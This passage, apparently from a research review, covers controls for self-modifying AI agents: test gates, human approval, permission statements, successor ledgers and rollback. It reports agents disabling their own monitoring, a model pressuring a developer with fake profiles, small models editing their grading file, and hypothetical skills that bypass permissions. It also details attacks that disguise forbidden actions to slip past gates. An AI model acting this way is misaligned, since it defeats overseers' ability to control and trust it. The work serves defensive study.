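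The result does not carry over directly to agents that use a model hosted by another company, because they have no access to the weights, although they may still be able to edit their instructions, memory or harness. As far as their public documentation shows, the commercial products that Zhou and colleagues surveyed do not change weights either. However, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes to deployed systems, meant to adapt from experience with little or no human input. With less human input, fewer people are in a position to ask what else a new model will affect.

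A constructed environment is also reliable only if its boundaries hold. In another project, Meta told one of its models to hack a fictitious company in a test environment, and the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Meta said that Irregular, a contractor helping to run the tests, had incorrectly allowed the model to reach the internet. The kelp results come from a separate experiment, so this incident does not cast doubt on them. But it shows that even specialists can be wrong about what an agent can access, and a company that has added permissions over several years is likely to have a less accurate list of what its agent can access than a laboratory that built its system for one test.

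Irregular works in AI security, so it has a commercial interest in such problems. But not all its findings are alarming: it also reports that agents were less likely to retrain the model when there was an obvious fix to the application, and that they often had more trouble finishing a replacement than proposing one.

Evidence from actual work is still scarce, but OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, describes the tasks as routine coding.

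### Controls on scope and on release

Irregular recommends controlling both whether changing the model is within the scope of the agent's task and how the company evaluates and approves any resulting model, with each control covering a weakness in the other.

Limiting the task's scope stops the kelp agent before it starts training. The manager could tell it to repair the application and leave the model alone, but the agent might not follow that instruction, so it would be safer to also withdraw its permission to change the weights for that job. If the agent reports that it cannot fix the translator any other way, the manager can then widen the task, knowing what she is agreeing to.

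Limiting scope does not help once somebody has decided to allow retraining. The new model might still have memorised a confidential file, and permission to train it does not establish that it is fit for use. Irregular therefore also wants the company to evaluate and approve the new model. The approval has to cover every service that will load the new checkpoint, because a model that is fine for translating kelp may be unacceptable in a customer service assistant.

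The deployment path is a natural place for this approval gate. An agent might retrain a model, edit its weights directly, or download a different one, but the new model affects other people only when a service loads it. If the server accepts only signed checkpoints, and the agent can neither sign them nor change the server's rules, the agent can experiment freely on a test copy without replacing the deployed model.

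An agent can pressure the person who approves its changes. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested an Anthropic model that created online profiles and used them to push a software developer to approve malicious code it had submitted to an open-source project. The developer did not approve it. An engineer who receives messages praising a new checkpoint should therefore check who sent them, and give more weight to test results that the agent could not have altered.

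Companies could also give the agent and the application separate checkpoints. Irregular's system already ran two instances, so a second saved copy would mainly have taken up disk space, about 54 gigabytes for a model with 27 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. The company would have to apply every legitimate model update twice, and the agent could still damage the application's model. But the agent would no longer change itself when it repaired the translator, and the company would still have an unaltered agent to investigate what had gone wrong.

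## Testing a change before an agent may keep it

After the kelp experiment, Irregular recommended that a company evaluate a retrained model before putting it into service. Two systems from 2026 apply a similar rule to changes to the harness, while the model's weights stay fixed. In both, the agent may keep a proposed change only if it passes a test that the agent cannot edit.

### A credit check that has to follow a new rule

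*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulates a lender's system for screening the owners of companies. The system receives an alert when, for example, an owner's name matches an official list or a press report. It flags the case if that kind of match counts under the rules and the person's stake is at least 25%. Then a regulator reinterprets the rule, so the old check flags too many people and the system has to repair itself.

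The agent may edit its instructions, its tool-calling logic, and the choice and arrangement of its building blocks, such as the ownership check. It may not change the weights, which a reviewer cannot read line by line. A provider could also describe the permitted edits in advance, which might help it qualify for the EU AI Act's exception for planned changes.

The local loop proposes small edits, such as raising the 25% threshold or ignoring one kind of match. If it fails three times in a row to fix the same kind of error, the global loop proposes replacing the whole check with another from a library. Some rule changes require a replacement. Suppose the regulator decides that only a person's effective stake counts. Someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns 30% of the borrower has an effective stake of 18%. A check that covers only one link in the ownership chain can't calculate that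 figure, even with a new threshold.

The gate tests each edit on past cases, which the system first relabels according to the new rule. An edit has to meet two conditions:

- It must reduce the kind of error that prompted it by more than chance is likely to explain (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval must be above zero).
- Of the cases that the current version decides correctly, it may get no more than 0.5% wrong.

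In one run with the effective-stake rule, the local loop proposed ignoring matches with official designations. This would have removed 287 false alarms and added only four, easily meeting the first condition. But it would also have reversed 864 of 6,696 correct decisions (12.9%), mostly by clearing people the lender should have flagged, so the gate rejected it. The global loop later proposed the effective-stake check, which cut the false alarm rate by 26.3 percentage points and reversed only 21 correct decisions, and the gate accepted it.

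Before an accepted edit goes into service, the gate logs the test result and the harness's hashes from before and after the edit. It also logs rejected edits. The entries form a hash chain, so removing or reordering one breaks the chain. An auditor can therefore establish which harness the gate approved, but not how a model hosted by another company will behave with it, since that company may change the model.

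### Fewer changes, and whether they were safer

Akhtyamov ran the simulation 90 times, with three kinds of rule change, three levels of severity and ten repetitions of each combination. For comparison, Akhtyamov also ran the same two loops with a simpler check, which accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent work. Analysts in the simulation reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so a system that wrongly stopped flagging people would appear to be improving.

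| | With the gate | With the simpler check |
|---|---|---|
| Edits proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Edits accepted | 144 | 550 |
| Accepted edits that increased errors on separate past cases | 0 | 309 |
| Most edits accepted in one run | 4 | 13 |
| Runs that ended with over 10% of flags missed | 0 | 49 |

At medium severity, when the regulator narrowed the kinds of match that counted, the gated and ungated systems both ended with a false alarm rate of 2.0%. But the ungated system missed 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged, while the gated one missed 1.8%. A manager who watched only false alarms would not have seen this difference.

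The gated runs made fewer changes and safer decisions, but their safety did not come from accepting few changes. When the gate used past cases labelled under the old rule, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exactly correct repair 470 times, and the system kept flagging far too many people. Even the gate with properly labelled cases was sometimes too strict. In the most severe version of the effective-stake change, it rejected the correct repair 24 times, and only five of ten runs recovered. Raising the tolerance from 0.5% to 1% let all ten recover without admitting a harmful edit. When the regulator only raised the threshold, the ungated system ended up almost as accurate as the gated one, because the visible errors indicated the right repair.

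The zero in the table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the separate past cases came from the same stream as the gate's own and were labeled by the same rule. An edit that passed on one set would almost always pass on the other. The contrast with the ungated runs is better evidence. The simulation also generated proposals by random search through a fixed list of edits that already contained the right repair, rather than with a language model. A language model writing its own instructions could propose edits with side effects that the past cases do not cover.

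### The Self-Healing Harness

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate with real language models that wrote new rules for themselves as they worked. The process has four stages: detect, notice, heal and validate.

In the detect stage, an evaluation service scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1 after each turn. The service looks for either a stall, meaning ten scores without a meaningful gain while the best so far is below 0.5, or a drop of more than 0.15 from the best score. A low score alone does not trigger an alarm, because the agent may be only halfway through a long task. After finding a stall or drop, the service checks for a specific fault, such as a wrong tool call, and only a confirmed fault becomes a test case.

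The notice stage records the problem in a workspace outside the conversation, where the agent can look it up. In the heal stage, the agent examines what went wrong and writes a rule, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action". The rule takes effect immediately but provisionally. The gate controls only whether the rule lasts, so a bad rule could do damage during its trial. Akhtyamov's gate is safer in this respect because it tests an edit before deployment.

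The validate stage replays up to three sessions in which the agent failed and up to two protected cases, sessions where it did something well. The rule becomes permanent only if it raises the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and no score falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

When a session cannot be replayed, the harness checks the next three sessions instead. It keeps the rule if the fault stops or becomes at least five percentage points less frequent. This evidence is much weaker because it includes no protected cases. If there is no earlier record, the harness also treats the fault as having occurred in every earlier session, so a rule can pass even if the fault recurs in two of the three new sessions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay was impossible, the agents proposed 70 rules and the harness kept all of them.

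In 16 comparisons covering four models and three families of tasks, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the harness kept 1,244. Replay rejected 383, and 211 of those had improved the original failure but made something else worse. That is about a quarter of the rules that replay decided. A gate that checked only whether the original failure had improved would have kept all 211. The true number of harmful rules may be higher, because two protected cases cannot reveal much.

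The performance gains were small. Agents with the harness completed more tasks in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. In the larger of those two studies, the average score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Tayebati and colleagues did not run a version that kept every rule without testing it, so the gains may come from writing rules, not from testing them.

Rules that pass separately can also cause problems together. On one set of tasks, an agent using the model GPT-5.6 Luna started slightly better than the same agent without the harness and ended slightly worse, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted one another or competed for the model's attention. The harness retested all the rules together, but only on stored failures, and it checked for large drops in single cases, so it missed a small decline spread over many tasks.

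The design assumes the agent is not trying to defeat the gate. The agent has no tools for editing the evaluator, the gate, the test cases or the record of accepted rules. But Tayebati and colleagues do not defend against an agent that finds a way around these limits, stores its changes somewhere else, or writes a rule whose harm the scores do not measure. Their results are therefore evidence only about agents that make mistakes without hiding what they are doing.

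### Why the agent must not control its tests or its approver

Even an honest agent can approve a bad change if it writes the test, because the same misunderstanding can shape both the change and the test. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had models write programs to play Atari games, along with tests for those programs. GPT-5.5's Pong program lost 21–0 but scored perfectly on the tests GPT-5.5 had written. Letting the agents change their tests only by making them stricter did not reliably help, because a stricter test can still measure the wrong thing.

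The remedy was a hidden test that the agent could neither write nor inspect, and that returned only "accept" or "reject". With this test, GPT-5.5's average score in the game Breakout rose from 7.4 to 15.2. When the agent could also see its scores on the hidden test, the average was only 8.3. Each average comes from three runs, and the results vary a lot, but they fit the concern that an agent given detailed scores will start working to raise those scores.

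In their survey of self-improving systems, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) apply this separation to the approval of lasting changes as well as to tests. Without it, a coding agent could save a trick for bypassing permissions as a reusable skill, and that skill would score well on a test that rewards finished tasks. The agent might then change the procedure for admitting new skills to skip the security check. This second change is worse because it affects every later decision. Gong and colleagues therefore want any change to the tests or the approval process to go to an authority that the change cannot alter or replace.

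Approval by a second model is not a sufficient test, because the two models may overlook the same faults if they learned from similar data. A company could reduce this problem by checking results against facts that no model supplies, such as whether a file still exists after the agent has finished. A model may also behave differently when it expects a test.

### How a bad change passes by chance

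A bad change can still pass a test that the agent cannot modify if the agent gets enough attempts. Suppose a fixed test compares each proposed version with the current one. On most tasks both succeed or both fail, but on ten tasks only one succeeds. On each of those ten, the proposed version has a 40% chance of being the one that succeeds if the change is harmful, and a 70% chance if it is good. If a harmful change passes the test with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts with harmful changes passes is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

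| Wins needed out of ten | One harmful change passes | At least one of 20 passes | At least one of 100 passes | One good change passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.6% | 97% | Nearly 100% | 85% |
| 9 | 0.17% | 3% | 15% | 15% |

If an agent keeps any version that scores higher, which takes six wins, it will almost certainly accept a harmful change within 20 attempts. Requiring nine wins makes this much less likely but also rejects 85% of good changes. A larger test reduces both errors. With 100 deciding tasks and a pass mark of 55 wins, a harmful change passes about 0.2% of the time and a good one almost always passes. But over 100 attempts, the chance of accepting at least one harmful change rises to around 15%.

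The calculation treats the attempts as independent, which is optimistic. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, note that an agent learns from earlier results on the same test, so its later proposals fit that test better even if they are no better elsewhere. Their gate reveals only which version won and requires stronger evidence as the number of attempts and accepted changes grows. With a total error probability of 5% and eight candidates per round, their formula allows a 0.16% chance of error in the first comparison. By the hundredth round, after three accepted changes, the allowed chance is less than one in a quadrillion.

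Experiments show the same problem. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) let small language models revise their instructions for school mathematics problems and tested the changes on 40 problems. When no real improvement was available, accepting every change that raised the score led to an average of 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them did not help on fresh problems. A stricter test accepted fewer than one change per run.

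A gate can also be too strict. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared several gates for changes to a harness. A lenient gate accepted any change with a higher score, and 45.59% of the changes it accepted were not improvements. One very strict gate accepted nothing in any run, so its agents never improved. The paper's own gate tolerates small losses and spreads its allowance for error over the whole run. Only 2.78% of the changes it accepted were not improvements, and its agents finished with slightly higher scores than those with the lenient gate.

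Bad changes do not always lower the final score. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the simplest method accepted 75 useless or harmful changes in 30 runs and their gate accepted none, yet the final systems were about equally accurate because the good changes outweighed the bad ones. That is reassuring if only accuracy matters, but less so if an agent's changes can also affect security or fairness, which an accuracy test does not measure.

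### Automatic tests and human approval

Automatic tests are much faster than human review, but they still add time and cost. On one set of tasks, the Self-Healing Harness increased the average time per attempt from 17 to 109 seconds, and overall it raised costs by 72%. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. The median wait rose from 3.9 hours for their earlier reviews to 13.5 hours for their later ones, probably because work was piling up and not because they were reading more carefully.

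Tests and human reviewers can each catch problems the other misses, so their coverage is hard to compare. A test can show that an edit would reverse 864 of 6,696 past decisions, which no reviewer could work out by reading the edit. A recruiter who reads a new instruction to rank people lower for employment gaps can object to it even if nobody thought to write a test for parental leave. But she has to see the instruction, and approval prompts often hide what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 31 reports the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed the command that would run a script but not what the script would do. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval.

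Fatigue helps explain why people do that. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in reviewers' behaviour. Reviewers approved 30.1% of agents' code in their earlier reviews and 36.8% in their later ones, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Fatigue doesn't affect tests, but they become less reliable as an agent repeatedly tries to pass them, so a company has to replace its test cases from time to time.

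Testing and human review work better in sequence, with the test first. Akhtyamov's gated system proposed about 83 edits per run and accepted fewer than two. At ten minutes each, a person would need almost 14 hours to review every proposal but only about 16 minutes to review the accepted ones. The review adds new evidence only if the reviewer looks for problems the test could not measure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers found agents' code hard to review and sometimes relied on its having passed its tests.

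People also need to check the test itself. In the credit system, someone on the compliance staff would have to turn the regulator's new interpretation into the rule that relabels the past cases. If she misread it, the gate would reject correct repairs and accept edits that repeated her mistake, and the log would record those edits as having passed.

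## Identity, permissions and rollback for agents that change themselves

A hash can identify a harness that rarely changes, as in Akhtyamov's system. A model with fixed weights is even easier to identify, since its hash stays valid as long as the model is in use. But if an agent learns by changing its weights, the hash is out of date after the first update. The operator could calculate a new hash after each update to identify the new weights, but it would not show whether the agent still had only the permissions it started with.

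A name has the opposite weakness, because it stays the same even when the agent changes. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governable Individuals*, note that an agent can rewrite its own skills and keep its name, and that a company hosting the model can replace the model without renaming it. They propose identifying a learning agent by a signed statement of what it may do.

### An identity based on permissions

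The operator writes the statement before the agent starts work. It covers the agent's purpose, the actions it must never take, the limits of its authority, its capabilities, how it organises its memory and who may update it. Qin and colleagues have robots in mind, so it also lists the bodies the agent may control. A hash of the statement, called the identity digest, is public. Because the statement does not describe the weights, the digest stays the same as the agent learns.

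A gate outside the agent enforces the statement. It intercepts each action, checks what the action would do, regardless of its label, and refuses anything beyond the agent's permissions. In *Governed Individuation*, a companion report by Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), an edit labelled "update_value" counts as tampering if it changes the file that grades the agent's work. The gate also has to check actions in combination. An agent may be allowed to read a password and to send data over the network, but not to send the password over the network.

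The digest resembles an RXSWIN, which also stays the same when a software change does not affect an approval. But a carmaker decides for itself whether a change affects the approval, whereas the gate checks every action, even if nobody has noticed that the agent changed.

| Change | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Learn that a glass shelf flexes, and adjust the robot's grip | The agent alone |
| Add a skill that works within existing permissions | The agent alone |
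| Give up a permission | The agent alone |
| Adopt a rule to override grip limits when unsure | Only with the operator's signature |
| Exchange one permission for another | Only with the operator's signature |
| Move to a different robot body | Only with the operator's signature |
| Switch to another company's model | Only with the operator's signature |

Learning and new skills go into a signed log and do not change the digest. A signed change to the statement produces a new digest, so outsiders can see that the agent's permissions have changed. The rule about grip limits needs a signature, even though it is stored as a memory, because it would let the robot ignore a limit. Exchanges of permissions also need a signature because an agent could otherwise trade a harmless permission for a dangerous one.

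Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a stricter rule. Suppose a user lets a coding agent find out why a test is failing. The agent then saves text from an untrusted source as a standing rule, or hands the work to a second agent. The permissions are the same, but the user never assessed the agent now using them. Zhang and Zhang would have each permission list the kinds of change under which it stays valid, and any other change would suspend it. They also count a new stage of the task as a change, because an agent that moves from testing code to releasing it could make mistakes that reach customers, even though it may be identical to the one the user authorised.

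### Two models, 24 identical answers

A statement of permissions does not show which model is running. The operator must sign before the agent switches to another company's model, but that rule is hard to enforce if the model's host can switch models without notice. Qin and colleagues tested whether a set of questions could be used to detect such a switch.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered the same 24 multiple-choice questions three times. The questions covered subjects such as planning a task, refusing a request and telling a permitted action from a similar forbidden one. Both models chose the sound answer every time, and pressing them to be efficient changed none of their answers. An operator who relied on this test would not have noticed if one model had replaced the other.

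The test's design made agreement likely. According to the companion report, the sound answer was always option A, so a program that always picked the first option would have matched too. The questions were also so easy that they could not reliably distinguish one good model from another. If two unrelated models each gave the sound answer 99% of the time, independently on each question, both would get all 24 right in about 62% of tests (0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 0.62).

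Harder questions might have distinguished these two models, but no fixed set can prove which model is running. Two models can agree on every question in the set and differ on the next one, and a supplier that knows the questions can train a replacement to give the expected answers. A changed answer doesn't prove that the model was replaced either, because the agent may have learned something. The questions are still useful as an alarm, because an operator should investigate any agent that starts choosing unsafe answers, whether the cause is a new model or something the agent learned.

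Proving which weights are running would require cryptographic or hardware evidence, such as a hardware-signed hash. Qin and colleagues consider this an open problem, at least for suppliers that adapt to the checks. After an accident, an investigator would want that evidence as well as the digest, which establishes what the agent was allowed to do that day. Only dated copies of the agent's weights and memory could show what it had learned by then.

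### Checking what an action does

Qin and colleagues prove that nothing the agent learns can widen its permissions, provided that it cannot write to the statement, the gate or the store of signatures. The probability that it ever exceeds its permissions is at most the sum of three probabilities:

- that the gate misjudges an action's effects
- that someone gets around the gate
- that someone forges a digest or signature

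None of these depends on how good the agent's judgement is. If all three were close to zero, even a badly trained agent would stay within its permissions. But the chance of at least one misjudgement grows with the number of actions. If the gate missed one forbidden action in 10,000 and the agent attempted 10,000 such actions, the chance that at least one got through would be 63%.

Qin and colleagues measured how often four versions of a gate misjudged actions. They disguised each of four forbidden actions (changing the file used to grade the agent, reading a secret, changing a policy and altering the log) in eight ways, making 32 attacks. A gate that checked actions by name let through 75% of the attacks. Searching for forbidden text reduced this to 50%, and working out which file a path led to reduced it to 25%. A gate that also monitored which files the program opened let none through.

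Zero failures in 32 attempts is limited evidence that the gate is reliable, because the true failure rate could be as high as 9% even if the attacks were a random sample. They were not random, and they included a method that had beaten earlier gates before Qin and colleagues built this one. The gate also watched only files opened within the agent's own process, so it would need extra monitoring for programs that the agent started separately.

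More varied work is harder to check. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no checker can correctly predict the effects of every possible program. Qin and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the agent to a limited set of actions that a monitor can follow, which also makes the agent less useful. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a monitor on broader office work, including email, cloud documents and procurement. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could block actions, one agent's rate of carrying out unsafe ones fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. That is a large improvement, but the error rate is still too high for the proof to provide much assurance.

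The need for a gate varies between models. In tests by Qin and colleagues, two small models running without a gate tried to edit the file that graded them in 27% and 31% of runs, and each tried in all 12 runs of its hardest task. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had to choose between permitted and forbidden actions and never chose a forbidden one. The small models' rates are therefore a poor guide to how stronger models behave, although the stronger models faced a different and probably easier test.

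### Signatures that become routine

The scheme also relies on the operator to read what she signs. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a signature demanded too often becomes a formality. If a company runs 200 agents and each asks for one new permission a week, the operator receives 40 requests per working day. At ten minutes each, they would take almost seven hours, so she would soon start signing faster. A narrow statement of permissions makes this worse, because the agent reaches its limits more often. A broad one reduces the number of requests, but only by granting most of the permissions in advance.

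Even people who are not tired approve many unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about actions an agent proposed. In one scenario, a user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The request looks fine because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

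| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but after adjustment the added benefit over the full log could plausibly have been zero. The sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so they do not measure what happens to someone who signs requests for months.

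The study does suggest how to word a request for a signature. "Allow skill 14 to use the network" sounds minor, but if the agent can already read customer records, the request should state that approval could let it send those records outside the company. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone, which would help an operator decide which requests to spend her time on. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working, so a long run of signatures is poor evidence that the agent has earned more authority.

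Qin and colleagues suggest a lighter signature for routine changes within a range that the operator has approved in advance. This would reduce the workload, but people may not be good at setting the range. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote policies beforehand with people who decided on each request as it appeared. Those who decided case by case approved 40.3% of the requests that went beyond the agent's task. Policies written beforehand did worse, blocking 25 percentage points less overreach among the first 94 participants. Only 16 of the 94 wrote policies, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and trained operators might do better. A company that wants to approve a range in advance should still test it on past requests first.

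### One allowance, two successors

Checking agents one at a time can miss a problem, even with a perfect gate and a careful operator. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and run as a single copy. It produces two new versions of itself. A reviewer finds that both changes are harmless and that each version stays within the original's limits, so each inherits those limits. Together the two versions can now spend 200 units, and two copies are running instead of one, although neither has broken a rule.

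Permissions can also combine across versions. If one version can read sensitive data and the other can contact outside addresses, together they could send the data out, though nobody authorised that. A digest of the permissions would not reveal the extra copy, because both versions could present the same digest.

Zhu and Wang propose a shared ledger outside the agents that records every version, its parent, its permissions and what it has spent. Each payment requires the ledger's approval. In their prototype, two active versions cannot hold the same permission. Suppose the original agent, A, can pay suppliers and book travel. It spends 25 units before version B takes over paying suppliers and version C takes over booking travel. The amounts after the split are hypothetical.

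| Event | Spent so far | A can spend | B can spend | C can spend | D can spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A starts | 0 | 100 | – | – | – |
| A spends 25 | 25 | 75 | – | – | – |
| B and C replace A | 25 | Retired | 45 | 30 | – |
| B spends 20 | 45 | Retired | 25 | 30 | – |
| B fails, and D replaces it using A's old software | 45 | Retired | Retired | 30 | 25 |

Every row adds up to 100 because the ledger divides what A has left instead of copying A's original limit. B and C can split their shares again, but adding successors never increases the total.

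The ledger retires A and activates B and C in one indivisible step. If it did this in two steps, a crash between them could leave all three able to spend, or none. When a single successor is waiting to take over, the ledger also reserves the remaining allowance, so the old version cannot spend money its replacement is about to receive. Zhu and Wang interrupted such a replacement at 16 points. The system recovered to the state before the replacement in 12 cases and to the state after it in the other four, never with both versions active or with neither.

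D runs the same software as A, but the ledger treats it as a new version with a new number. It needs fresh approval and receives only what remained of B's allowance. If D inherited A's identity, it might also recover A's allowance of 100, and an agent could refill its budget by arranging to be rolled back. A car's freshness check applies a similar rule to old update packages. Qin and colleagues instead restore the earlier digest along with the earlier statement of permissions. That is reasonable for a record of what an agent may do, but the digest alone cannot show how much of an allowance is left.

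When version A is retired, its successors B, C and D can keep operating. If the operator instead discovers that A should never have had its permissions and revokes them, the successors lose theirs too, because the ledger records each version's full ancestry. A copy that was offline at the time may not have received the revocation, but the ledger will reject its next payment. The same software can return to work only with a new grant from an independent authority, which can issue it only when no other version in the group is active.

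### What the proofs assume and the tests cover

Zhu and Wang prove that versions cannot exceed the original allowance between them, that revocation reaches every descendant and that a restored version does not recover spent permissions. The proofs rest on ten assumptions, which come down to these:

- Every protected action passes through the ledger's check, and the check takes account of everything about the action that matters.
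- The records are authentic and permanent. They include every version's ancestry, and each check consults the list of revocations.
- The ledger makes each change completely or not at all, and it does not charge twice when an agent repeats the same request.
- Whoever approves a new version is independent of whoever proposed it, and no transfer exceeds what the old version had left.

Recording every action in the ledger is probably the hardest condition to meet in practice. If B has a company card number in its memory, it might buy something online without the ledger recording the purchase.

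The prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases. Most cases involved changes to six parts of an agent: its code, its choice of model, its skills and dependencies, its memory policy, the program that translates its policies into rules, and the settings that enforce them.

| Test | Allow | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless rewrite of each part | 6 | – |
| A change to each part that narrows permissions | 6 | – |
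| A change to each part that widens permissions | – | 6 |
| A change to each part that weakens the controls | – | 6 |
| An ordinary replacement, and a new grant from an independent authority | 2 | – |
| Copying an allowance to two successors, and hiding extra authority further down the line | – | 2 |
| Using revoked authority, and reusing an old approval after a rollback | – | 2 |
| An agent approving itself, and old and new versions running together | – | 2 |
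| **Total** | **14** | **18** |

Simpler rules did worse than the ledger. Letting permissions last for a whole session allowed all 18 violations. Requiring fresh approval after any change stopped the violations but also blocked all 14 legitimate changes. Checking each successor separately against the original limits came close to the ledger, with the right answer in 29 cases. However, one of its three mistakes let two successors copy the allowance, which the ledger is designed to prevent.

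Zhu and Wang chose the cases and wrote the simplified rules themselves, so these scores show which mistakes each rule allows, not how often the mistakes occur in practice. The cases also state what each change does, so the prototype does not have to work out whether a rewrite is harmless, which is often the difficult part. It also does not verify digital signatures or confirm who is sending a request, and it cannot handle a version that merges two parents.

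The prototype's definition of a version also includes an agent's memory policy and its route to a model, but not the memory's contents or the model's weights. An agent could therefore learn a great deal, or its supplier could replace the model, without the ledger recording a new version. Zhu and Wang state that a real deployment would have to add any other part that affects security. But if the memory's contents were added, every new note would create a version that needs approval, which would bring back the problem of routine signatures.

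They also connected the prototype to the Darwin Gödel Machine. They used its editing tool to make one change they had written themselves, then started the changed agent, and the ledger rejected a request from the old version. They did not run the machine's full self-improvement loop, so the test shows that the ledger can work with such software but not how it performs with hundreds of versions.

### Restoring a file without restoring behaviour

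The ledger can ensure that D has the right permissions, but not that it behaves as A did. An agent's instructions affect what it stores in memory, and its memory may affect what it later trains on. If someone corrects faulty instructions after a month, the agent still has the memories it formed while following them. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) calls this effect a ratchet. If the agent has also retrained on its answers from that month, clearing its memory will not be enough either, because its weights have changed.

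Tallam tested the memory part of this argument. An agent built on GPT-4.1 mini started with a description of itself as careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that told it to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. The agent then received five messages from users who wanted quick answers, and it decided what to remember. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories.

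At each stage the agent gave advice on five work problems, such as whether to install an urgent security patch that might break a customer's system. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7.

| Agent's state | Concise, decisive style | Match with its current description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
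| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the style score by 5.0 points, and 3.4 points (68%) remained after the original description was restored. Anyone who inspected the description would have found the original text, but the agent no longer behaved as that text described.

The result is believable but less surprising than it sounds. One of the five messages asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness, so its memory may have contained much the same instruction as the edited description. Tallam also did not send the same messages to an agent with its original description. That agent might have stored the same notes, which would mean that the users' messages caused the lasting change, not the edit. The practical lesson for an operator is the same either way, because restoring the description did not restore the behaviour.

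A second experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. Tallam collected 240 responses from two small models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and measured how far each response differed in meaning from the original agent's. After the restoration, the differences were on average 78% and 80% as large as they had been with the edited description and memories. But the memory was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the edited description. It may have changed the responses for other reasons, for example by encouraging short replies. Tallam acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate leftover effects of memory from the general effect of giving a model different text. The experiment also did not measure how much two responses from an unchanged agent would differ.

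A safer rollback restores the instructions, memory and weights from the same moment. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes version control for an agent's memory that restores a complete earlier snapshot. The alternative is to leave the memory unchanged and instruct the model to act as though later events had not happened, which requires it to disregard information it can still access.

Restoring even a complete snapshot does not remove whatever misled the agent. A malicious email, for example, will still be in the mailbox when the restored agent opens it. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) tested restored agents that could still see the harmful message but were warned to ignore it. An agent using GPT-4o completed 35% or 45% of its tasks, depending on which model managed the recovery, compared with 42.5% when nobody had misled it. An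 agent using the weaker GPT-4o mini completed only 7.5% or 12.5%, compared with 20%, often because it did not act on the warning. Removing the email before restarting the agent would be more dependable, if the operator can find it.

A rollback can also cause harm by erasing an agent's record of payments and orders. Suppose B ordered 20 units' worth of parts before it failed. D starts with A's old memory, which has no record of the order, so D places it again. Zhu and Wang's ledger recognises a repeated request only if it carries the same identification number, and D would probably give its order a new one. The ledger would then approve the second purchase, because D has 25 units left. To prevent this, the operator would have to give D a list of what B had already bought.
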